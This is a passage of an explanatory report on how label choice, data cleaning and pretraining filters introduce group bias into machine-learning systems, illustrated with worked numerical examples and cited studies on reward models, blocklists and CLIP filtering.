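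Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the developers of a Latin American child-welfare model tried five possible targets and chose the one the model could predict best, which was entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore identifies children who resemble the agency's past cases.

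Comparing possible labels beforehand doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on 1,024 patients from the health-care cost data, about 3% of those available. They report that this sample was enough to identify the label with the least bias. Someone still has to propose a better label and collect it.

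### Labels that record people's judgements

For many tasks, the label is an annotator's judgement. Classifiers that look for abusive posts, for example, learn from posts that people have marked as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Annotators were significantly less likely to mark the same tweets as offensive when made aware of their dialect, so at least part of the problem lay in the labelling. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

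Prejudice among annotators seems to explain some of this, but perhaps not much. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The correlation was only 0.089, so the scale accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Removing the most prejudiced annotators would probably leave most of the problem in place. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators with such beliefs were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could remove harmless posts by Black users and leave up posts that attack them.

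Chatbot developers rely on similar judgements. They ask annotators which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict the choice, and then train the chatbot to give answers the reward model scores highly. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software rules to translate the texts into African American Language, another name for African American English, and kept the original preferences. All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often after translation, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model gave the higher score to refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but to giving out a PIN when it was in dialect.

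All 17 models also gave the mainstream answers higher scores than the translated ones. This result looks weaker on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people wrote the dialect versions: six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, but nine scored the dialect version higher. The rule-based translations can sound unnatural, which may partly explain their lower scores. However, the researchers had to score the human-written texts without a prompt, which is not how reward models are normally used. The study also does not establish that annotators caused the bias, since the training data may have contained too little dialect.

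Some preference labels are based on which model wrote the answer rather than on anyone's judgement of it. The benchmark that Mire and colleagues used includes pairs in which the "preferred" answer is the one from the stronger language model. The label is a proxy for quality, and it is wrong whenever the weaker model gave the better answer.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This result shows how much the choice of whose answers to keep can change the labels, although the study was not designed to compare demographic groups.

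### Why deleting race or sex does not remove the difference

The health-care cost algorithm did not use race, yet its scores understated how ill Black patients were. The developers of the child-welfare model deliberately left out indigenous status, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that indigenous children still received higher risk scores than other children, by a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78. In both cases, other inputs carried enough information about race or indigenous status to produce the disparity.

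The invented clinic shows how. Neither model in this table knows which group a patient belongs to.

| Patient | Conditions | Actual cost | Score from last year's cost | Score from number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $5,250 |
| Group A | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Group B | 3 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $5,250 |
| Group B | 4 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |

Deleting each patient's group from the data changes nothing as long as the data still include last year's cost, which already reflects the lower spending in B. If the clinic also deletes last year's cost, the model can use only the number of conditions, and it predicts $1,750 per condition, the average of the two groups. Its predictions are now wrong by $750 or $1,000 for every bill in the table, but they rank the patients correctly by need.

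More information can make a model worse when its label is a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that this happens under a certain condition. Let *Z* be an optional input and *X* the remaining inputs. If, among people with the same *X*, *Z* tends to rise with the label *Y′* but fall with the true outcome *Y*, or the other way round, the developer should leave *Z* out. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with *Z*.

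Policing is their main example. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where it takes fewer offences to be arrested that often. That person has probably offended less, and so may be less likely to offend in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will raise this person's score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower it. But if people in heavily policed neighbourhoods offend more than their arrest records suggest, including the neighbourhood can improve the predictions. Arrest data alone cannot show whether they do.

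Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also trained two cost models on the synthetic data that Obermeyer's team released, which imitate the original patient records. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past costs. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients.

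Developers cannot always find the proxies, and some are too useful to remove. Suppose that managers used to hire 60% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally able applicants from group B. The groups are the same size, but 80% of A live in the north of the city and 80% of B in the south. A model given only the applicant's district will score northerners at 56% and southerners at 44%. The gap between the average scores of A and B shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7.2. If other inputs, such as the applicant's school or perhaps even the way they play a recruitment game, let the model identify an applicant's group correctly 95% of the time, the gap grows back to 16.2 points.

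The gap in decisions can be even larger. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50%, the model that knows only the district selects all northerners and no southerners. It therefore selects 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a wider gap than in the managers' own decisions.

### Whether to keep the protected attribute

Developers can use an attribute such as race as an input to the model, or use it only to check and correct the results. Most of the disagreement is about using it as an input. HealthITAnalytics describes a study of a clinical risk model in which leaving out race and ethnicity led to worse false negative rates and calibration for minority patients than for white patients. Adding them reduced these differences. Letting the effects of other inputs vary by race, or fitting a separate model for each group, did not help, possibly because some groups were too small.

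Including race in disease risk models may have only a modest practical benefit. AJMC's *Study examines the role of race in disease risk models* reports on models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The models that included race were better calibrated across groups, but this improved clinical decisions less than expected. A more accurate risk estimate changes a decision only if it moves the patient across a threshold.

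Whether race should be an input depends largely on whether the label is sound. If the label records a disease equally well in every group, race can help the model account for differences in risk that its other inputs miss. If the label is cost, race helps the model predict lower costs for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so Black patients' scores fall further below their needs. Calibration against cost would still improve, so better calibration alone does not justify including race.

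The case for recording the attribute but keeping it out of the model is stronger. Galdon Clavell and Magaard advised the child-welfare agency to record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, because no one could monitor the disparity using the model's own inputs. Such records may be incomplete, as at UC Davis, where race or ethnicity was missing for 9.7% of patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the bias in the cost algorithm if the hospital had not recorded race. They and the manufacturer then used race to measure how well the new label worked, without giving it to the model.

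## Cleaning: missing values, outliers and rebalancing

The UC Davis data lacked race or ethnicity for some patients, and most tables of records have similar gaps. These tables may also contain values that look impossible, labels that look wrong and very few examples of the outcome that matters. Developers often use automatic routines to handle these problems, especially if a system retrains every night on new records. Five cleaning steps are common, and each can distort the data more for some people than for others.

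| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping incomplete rows | All rows | Only the rows without blanks | Groups with more blanks, which lose part of their share of the data |
| Imputation | Blanks | Estimates | Groups with many blanks, if their true values differ from the estimates |
| Outlier repair | Extreme values | Typical values, or nothing | Small groups whose ordinary values are unusual in the whole table |
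| Label repair | Labels that a model finds improbable | The opposite labels | Groups whose outcomes follow a different pattern from the majority's |
| Rebalancing | Few examples of one outcome | More equal numbers of each outcome | Groups with many people at middling risk, whose scores may now cross the threshold |

### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following Rubin's 1976 framework. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with job applicants whose salary is missing. Let *R* = 1 mean that the salary is missing, let *X* be all the facts about the applicant, including the salary, and let *X*obs be the facts that the data contain.

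| Kind | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Administrative errors delete some salaries, whatever their size | P(*R* \| *X*) = P(*R*) |
| Missing at random | Applicants with less experience withhold their salary more often, and the data include years of experience | P(*R* \| *X*) = P(*R* \| *X*obs) |
| Missing not at random | Applicants with low salaries withhold them in the hope of a better offer, and nothing else in the data explains the blanks | P(*R* \| *X*) ≠ P(*R* \| *X*obs) |

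As with the loan outcomes in reject inference, the data alone can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random.

Real tables often contain all three kinds of missing values, and some of the causes differ between groups. Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that women who suspect pay discrimination may withhold their salary more often than men, and that people with disabilities may leave a question about disability blank. Some missing values look like real answers. If an application form preselects "AL" as the state, it records everyone who skips the question as living in Alabama.

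In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) compared missing values between demographic groups in five public datasets (two census, two credit and one heart disease). Historically disadvantaged groups had more missing values in four of six comparisons by sex, race or age, and in two of three comparisons that combined two attributes, such as white men versus Black women.

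Outliers and suspect labels showed no such general pattern, but this is only weak evidence that those errors are evenly spread. Missing values are easy to spot, whereas finding outliers and wrong labels takes software, which may mostly detect the kinds of error typical of the majority. Guha and colleagues had no verified records to check the software against.

### Dropping incomplete rows

The simplest way to deal with missing values is to delete every row that has one. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with a mean income of 50,000 in A and 30,000 in B. Income is missing for 10% of A and 40% of B, at random within each group. Deleting the incomplete rows leaves each group's mean income unchanged, but B's share of the data falls from 50% to 40%.

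Dropping incomplete rows removes more data as the number of columns grows. If groups A and B are equal in size and each of ten columns is independently blank for 5% of A and 10% of B, only 60% of A's rows and 35% of B's are complete. B then makes up 37% of the remaining training data.

When a developer drops rows with missing values from the training data, the system later scores people of a kind that the data left out, because an office still has to decide on applicants who leave a question blank. The child-welfare model that excluded children without information about their parents had this problem.

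In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured the effect of individual steps in 37 real data pipelines, most of them from Kaggle, a website where people share models and data. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model and examined which predictions changed. Two of the pipelines predicted who survived the Titanic, using data in which 20.2% of the rows had a blank. Both dropped those rows, which introduced a difference between men and women in the predictions. Two other pipelines filled the blanks with averages or common values and showed less bias. The data cover only 891 passengers, though, and the measurements on them were unstable.

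Removing more of one group than another doesn't always change the predictions much. A pipeline for predicting whether defendants in Florida would reoffend left out people with more than 30 days between arrest and screening, which removed more men than women. Biswas and Rajan found that this had almost no effect on bias, changing every measure by less than 0.005. However, they name race as the attribute they compared in this dataset, so the result may be weak evidence about bias between men and women.

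### Filling the gaps

Imputation keeps the incomplete rows and fills each blank with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the mean of all the recorded values. In the income example, each 100 people in A supply 90 incomes with a mean of 50, and each 100 in B supply 60 with a mean of 30. The pooled mean is therefore (90 × 50 + 60 × 30) / 150 = 42. It is higher than the true mean of 40 because B has fewer recorded incomes. After filling, the group means are:

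- A: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 42 = 49.2
- B: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 42 = 34.8

| Treatment of missing incomes | Mean of A | Mean of B | Gap | B's share of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None missing | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| Drop incomplete rows | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Fill with the pooled mean | 49.2 | 34.8 | 14.4 | 50% |
| Fill with each group's own mean | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% |

Replacing missing incomes with the pooled mean overstates the incomes of people in B who left theirs blank by 12 on average. This helps them when they apply for a loan, although some may then borrow more than they can repay. It harms them in a means test. If a benefit is open to people with incomes below 40, the office will refuse the 40% of B and 10% of A whose incomes it has filled in as 42, however little they earn.

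Filling each blank with the group's own mean restores the gap of 20, but the developer has to know who belongs to which group, and the blanks have to be random within each group. Suppose instead that half of B earns 20 and half earns 40, and that only low earners leave their income blank. The mean of B's recorded incomes is then 36.7. Filling the blanks with this figure overstates B's mean by 6.7 and the income of each person who left it blank by 16.7. The developer could not detect this mistake from the recorded incomes alone.

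More elaborate methods estimate a blank from similar rows or predict it from the other columns. A developer can also mark it as "unknown". Among the cases where Guha and colleagues found that imputing categories narrowed a gap between groups, 35 used this marker and 18 used another method. The marker can help when a value is missing for a reason. In one of their datasets, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them, and a model can learn this from the marker. But if people with disabilities leave a question blank more often than others, the marker can also become a proxy for disability.

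Guha and colleagues then tested whether automatic cleaning changes the gaps between groups. They evaluated 26,400 models of three types, comparing results with and without each kind of cleaning. For missing values, the version without cleaning dropped incomplete rows from the training data but still filled the blanks in the test data, because every person in the test needs a prediction. The table gives the share of comparisons in which imputation significantly narrowed or widened the gap.

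| Gap between groups in | Groups by one attribute: narrowed | Groups by one attribute: widened | Groups by two attributes: narrowed | Groups by two attributes: widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 14.8% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Precision | 30.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Selection rate | 24.1% | 36.1% | 22.2% | 38.9% |

A false negative here means that someone who deserved a good outcome, such as a loan, didn't get it. When Guha and colleagues divided people by one attribute, imputation widened the gap in false negatives between groups more than twice as often as it narrowed it, but tended to narrow the gap in precision. When they used two attributes, imputation narrowed both gaps more often than it widened them. The two-attribute comparisons include only people with both advantages and people with neither, leaving out those with only one, such as white women.

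Imputation reduced accuracy in only 13% of the single-attribute comparisons, so a developer who checked only accuracy would rarely see a reason to avoid it. But the results don't support dropping rows as a general rule either. They conflict with the Titanic example on some measures and agree with it on others.

Missing values in hospital records partly reflect who sees a doctor and which tests the doctor orders. Researchers tested several ways of filling them in, using simulations and real patient data, and found that none consistently reduced the disparities between groups. Two methods that worked equally well for patients overall could affect a marginalised group differently, so an average over all patients is a poor guide to which method to use.

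Other studies also found no method that is best everywhere. *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and colleagues, 2022) had already found that both the imputation method and the type of model can significantly affect fairness. Arif Khan and colleagues then compared 15 methods on seven datasets with six types of model, 29,736 combinations in all. They deleted values from complete data so they could compare the estimates with the true values. Estimating the missing values about equally well for each group did not necessarily make the model's errors more equal across groups.

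Their tests also covered cases where the reason for the blanks changes between training and use. This could happen if a salary question was optional when an employer collected its training data, but an administrative fault deleted some answers once the system was in use. Arif Khan and colleagues also worry about stability. If a system fills in very different salaries for the same person in two consecutive applications, and this changes the hiring decision, the process is arbitrary even if it is accurate on average.

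*Exploring the Influence of Missing Data Imputation in Group Fairness Metrics*, a 2026 paper by Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the comparison to very incomplete data. They tested six imputation methods on 13 datasets after deleting between 10% and 60% of the values. Why the values were missing, how they were imputed and which type of model was used all strongly affected fairness.

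*A Data-Centric Approach to Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Abreu and Lorena's summary of the wider project, reports that smaller gaps between groups often came with worse predictions. One neural-network method achieved almost perfect fairness scores, but the models trained on its output classified people poorly. Such a score means little on its own, since a model that refused every applicant would also have no gap in selection rates. The summary favours MICE, a method that predicts each incomplete column from the others in turn. Only MICE and filling with the mean kept the loss in the F1-score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, below 10%.

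### Removing outliers

The rule that rejects heights above eight feet relies on knowledge of human bodies, but most automatic rules only compare a value with the rest of its column. One common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another uses the interquartile range, the distance between the value that a quarter of the records fall below and the value that three quarters fall below. It flags anything more than 1.5 times that distance below the lower value or above the higher one.

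Such rules can flag valid values from a small group as errors. Suppose a laboratory measurement averages 50 in 950 patients and 75 in another 50, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 5 within each group. Across all 1,000 patients, the mean is 51.25 and the standard deviation is 7.4, so the first rule flags everything above 73.4. This includes about 62% of the smaller group and almost none of the larger one. The second rule has an upper limit of 64.8 and flags about 98% of the smaller group. If the developer replaces the flagged values with the column's mean, most of the smaller group will look like the majority. If the measurement is a sign of illness, a model trained on the altered data may miss the illness in these patients.

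Guha and colleagues tested both rules and a third that is applied to whole rows, replacing flagged values with the column's mean, median or most common value. This reduced accuracy in nearly half of the comparisons. It usually had no significant effect on the gaps between groups, but when it did, it usually widened them. For groups defined by one attribute, it widened the gap in false negative rates in 48.7% of comparisons and narrowed it in 3.7%. The interquartile rule was the most harmful, probably because it flagged so many correct values. The choice of replacement made no noticeable difference, so a developer would do better to reconsider the rule than to look for another replacement value.

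### Repairing labels

Label-repair software trains a model on the existing data and looks for records with labels to which the model assigns a low probability. A developer can then have a person check those records or have the software reverse the labels. Automatic reversal can replace a correct label with a wrong one, for instance when a minority's outcomes depend on something the model has not learned.

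In most of Guha and colleagues' comparisons, the software flagged a larger share of labels in the privileged group. The researchers reversed the flagged labels in the training data but not in the test data. Accuracy improved in more than 60% of comparisons. For groups defined by one attribute, the repairs narrowed the gap in false negative rates in 81% of comparisons, but they widened the gap in precision more often (47.6%) than they narrowed it (33.3%). The repairs also widened the gap in selection rates more than 75% of the time.

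For groups defined by two attributes, the gap in false negative rates narrowed in every comparison, but the comparisons covered only four datasets and three types of model. They also treated the test labels as correct, although the software would presumably have flagged some of them as wrong too. These repairs might appeal more to a lender that cares about turning away good borrowers than to one that cares about approving bad ones.

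### Rebalancing the outcomes

Many outcomes are rare. If only 10% of benefit applications contain an error, a model can be right 90% of the time by flagging none of them. To avoid this, developers often rebalance the training data so that positives, the examples with the outcome, make up about half. They can remove negatives (undersampling), add copies of the positives (oversampling), or use SMOTE to generate artificial positives from real ones that resemble each other. In the benefits example, counting each real positive nine times would also balance the data.

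Rebalancing makes the scores too high, because the model learns from data in which errors are much more common than in reality. To correct them, it helps to work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an application with features *x* contains an error are the product of two factors. The first is how much more common *x* is among applications with an error than among those without. The second is the odds of an error in the data as a whole. If the developer picks examples at random within each outcome, only the second factor changes. Let *π* be the share of positives in use and *π′* their share in the training data. Then

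correct odds = odds from the score × [*π* / (1 − *π*)] / [*π′* / (1 − *π′*)]

With *π* = 10% and *π′* = 50%, this means dividing the odds by nine. A score of 0.60 has odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Dividing by nine gives odds of 0.167, which is a probability of 0.167 / 1.167, or about 0.14. The formula assumes the scores would be calibrated on the rebalanced data. With SMOTE it is only an approximation, since the artificial positives are not a random sample of real ones.

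The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so an office that investigates the 100 highest-scoring applications will choose the same ones with or without it. But an office that uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected scores will investigate every application with a true risk of 10% or more. How this affects each group depends on how its risks are spread. In the following invented example, two groups have 1,000 applications each, and 10% of the 2,000 applications contain an error.

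| True risk | Score after rebalancing | Applications in A | Applications in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 900 | 700 |
| 24% | 0.74 | 0 | 200 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 100 | 100 |

If the scores were correct, a threshold of 0.5 would flag 100 applications in each group. With the uncorrected scores, it flags 100 in A and 300 in B. Of the 200 extra flags in B, 152 are wrong.

Biswas and Rajan also tried resampling in simple pipelines on four datasets, where it affected bias more than any other type of step. It increased bias on three of them, although it sometimes favoured the disadvantaged group. On German credit data, a decision tree model favoured men after both oversampling and undersampling. Uncorrected scores may explain part of these results, but resampling also changes which examples the model learns from, and undersampling can discard many of a small group's few records.

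Rebalancing each group separately can also make the same score mean a different risk in each group. If errors occur in 10% of A's applications and 20% of B's, and a developer raises both shares to 50% in the training data, correcting the scores requires dividing the odds by nine in A and by four in B. For a model that can tell the groups apart, an uncorrected score of 0.60 means a risk of about 14% in A and 27% in B, so a single threshold on uncorrected scores would hold A's applicants to a stricter standard.

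Developers may also rebalance the groups. In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), the researchers randomly removed majority members from American mortgage data until both groups were the same size. This changed the overall share of positive outcomes, even though they hadn't selected anyone by outcome. For example, if 10% of 800 people in one group and 25% of 200 in another have positive outcomes, the overall share is 13%. Cutting the larger group to 200 raises the share to 17.5%. The odds correction doesn't apply here, because the share of positives within each group hasn't changed.

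### How the steps combine

Other routine steps in preparing a table can matter as much as cleaning. In one of the Titanic pipelines, the developer extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names, which created a large difference between men and women. Another developer replaced 667 family names with numbers from 0 to 666. Biswas and Rajan think this introduced bias because the numbers impose an order that the names don't have. Giving each category its own column avoided the problem in their tests.

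Steps can also offset each other. Without two of its preparation steps, a pipeline for German credit data produced a model that gave men good ratings more often than women, by 11.7 percentage points. With both steps, the difference was half a point in women's favour. One of the two steps, which kept only the columns that best predicted the outcome, appears biased against men because it changed the prediction from good credit to bad for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. Removing each step that appears biased could therefore make the final decisions less equal.

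Some developers also estimate how much each record contributes to the model's performance and use that estimate to decide which records to discard. According to *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025), the effect on each group's share of the data depends partly on how the developer filled in missing values beforehand. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) warns that even small changes in preparation, such as a different way of removing outliers or of splitting the data into training and test sets, can substantially change the reported results. A fairness measurement may therefore no longer hold after the pipeline changes.

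Choosing the cleaning method carefully seems to help. Guha and colleagues looked at 60 combinations of dataset, group, type of data error and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one cleaning method did not widen the gap between groups. At least one method narrowed the gap in 30, and at least one both narrowed it and improved accuracy in only 17. Developers usually pick the most accurate method, so they may pass over one that treats the groups more equally.

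## Filtering: what is removed from the text and images that train large models

Large language models and image generators learn from hundreds of millions of web pages or more. Much of this material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Because there is far too much for anyone to read, developers rely on automatic filters. Most of these either keep a page or delete it, which makes them blunter than the cleaning methods for tables. The material that remains becomes pretraining data, from which a model learns general patterns before its developers adapt it to particular tasks.

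### How the filters decide

Developers often combine several of these filters.

| Filter | What it does | Where its standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Language detection | Estimates how likely a page is to be in the wanted language and drops those below a threshold | The texts that the detector learned from |
| Blocklist | Deletes every page that contains a listed word | Whoever wrote the list |
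| Toxicity classifier | Scores text for insults, threats or obscenity and drops whatever scores too high | The people who labelled its training examples |
| Quality classifier | Scores how closely a page resembles a chosen "good" source and keeps the closest | Whoever chose the source |

Google used the first two filters to build C4, a dataset of English web pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the company kept only pages that a detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. Google also deleted every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words.

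The blocklist deleted 30 million of the 395 million pages that had passed the other filters. Those pages were under 8% of the total but held 21% of the text, because they were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and a single listed word can remove a whole medical article or court ruling.

A developer who filters text with a toxicity classifier has to choose the score above which text is removed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments that people had rated, to C4. The classifier's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. A threshold of 0.3 removed 39% of C4, and one of 0.9 removed 5%. The raters' mistakes also affect what the filter removes. If they mark harmless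 posts in African American English as offensive, as annotators did in the Twitter datasets, the filter will tend to delete harmless pages in that dialect.

A quality classifier learns to tell pages in the chosen source from ordinary web pages. The developers of GPT-3 chose Wikipedia, books and a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, while those of LLaMA chose pages that Wikipedia cites. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of chosen and ordinary pages, Bayes' rule gives its ideal score for a page of kind *x*:

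score(*x*) = P(*x* | chosen source) / [P(*x* | chosen source) + P(*x* | web)]

Suppose parish newsletters make up 2% of the web but 0.5% of the chosen source. Their score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.2. Football reports that make up 2% of the web and 3% of the source score 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the football reports and removes the newsletters, however well written they are. A real classifier works from words and phrases rather than topics, but it also gives higher scores to whatever is common in the source. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to rate text as high-quality if it came from larger schools or from schools in wealthier or urban areas.

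### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 pages that C4's blocklist had deleted and grouped them by topic. Only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. They also read a small sample of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

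They then used a classifier to sort pages by dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

The 42% figure may be too high or too low for everyday writing in African American English, because the classifier behind it also picks out other kinds of text. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of the dialect to check 1,054 texts that the same classifier, trained on tweets, had picked out from C4. Among the texts it labelled with at least 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Nearly 15% of the pages classed as African American English before the blocklist was applied overlapped with hip-hop lyrics,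 which often contain words on the blocklist.

Pages classed as African American English were also scarce even without the blocklist, making up 0.11% of C4, compared with about 0.07% when the blocklist was used.

### The direction depends on the filter

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found eight types of method for keeping harmful text out of the training data. Some developers used only sources they trusted, blocked particular websites or had people help with the selection. Others only referred to their own safety policy, and the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, described no method. Outsiders can rarely reproduce a developer's filtering, so Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters they could reproduce.

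The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. Software found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the average share of mentions that each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from former colonies and from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

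| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist, mainly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase blocklist, mainly slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
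| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resembles pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, while both quality filters removed more mentions of men. The content of the pages explains part of the blocklist's effect. Among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The Hatebase list matched different text, and one of its most frequent matches was the inoffensive phrase "married to".

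The percentages removed can be a misleading guide to how much a filter changes the balance between women and men. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions. C4's blocklist would lower their share to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%. A large gap would remain with either filter, although Wikidata lists more men than women, which may exaggerate the gap.

The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the filtered text, so the filter's better gender balance is not a good reason to choose it as a safety measure.

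The results for dialect were more consistent. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American English and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American English texts average scores that made deletion more likely. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference source, even though its articles are mostly in mainstream English. The mainstream texts were about 50% longer on average, so the filters may have responded partly to length. Genre also affected the scores, with most filters favouring transcripts of conversations over tweets and lyrics.

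A strict quality filter can make a scarce dialect almost disappear from a dataset. Pages classified as African American English made up about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large web dataset, but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a version that keeps only its most educational pages.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. C4's blocklist and all three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. For the blocklist, the rates were 76.8% and 48.5%. But the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and the two toxicity classifiers showed little difference.

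The rates are high because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which can also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose the blocklist flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 20 about cisgender people but only 5 about transgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate would be 50% for cisgender people and 80% for transgender people, even though it flagged sentences about both groups equally often. The guardrails' rates could also be misleading if the flagged sentences about the two groups differ in content.

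Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the audit and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of the text that a guardrail had flagged. One toxicity classifier, for example, flagged a sentence about scraping off a little rough skin to examine a wart. Two people cannot represent the public's judgment, and these two disagreed on 15% of the sentences. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% does not show how often filters are wrong in general.

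### Filtering pictures by their captions

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and a common filter checks whether each caption matches its picture. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of numbers **x** and its caption into another list **y**. The filter calculates their cosine similarity, **x**·**y** / (|**x**| |**y**|), which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. It keeps pairs that score above a threshold. Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a research dataset, with a threshold meant to keep the highest-scoring 30%.

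CLIP learned from English captions, so it is worse at recognising when a caption in another language fits its picture. A filter based on CLIP kept 48% of English captions. At that rate, their share of the data would rise from 35.5% to about 57%. The filter kept captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" less often than those with other identity words, although nobody designed it to look for offensive content.

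To study gender, the researchers used Amazon software to label about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more faces labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Roughly 29% of the pictures labelled male passed the filter, compared with 25% of those labelled female. This difference of 3.8 percentage points widened the gap considerably because so few pictures passed overall. For race, pictures that CLIP associated with Black faces passed most often and those it associated with Asian faces least often. The gender and race labels are all software estimates, which may be less accurate for some people than for others.

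### Whether filtering changes what models do

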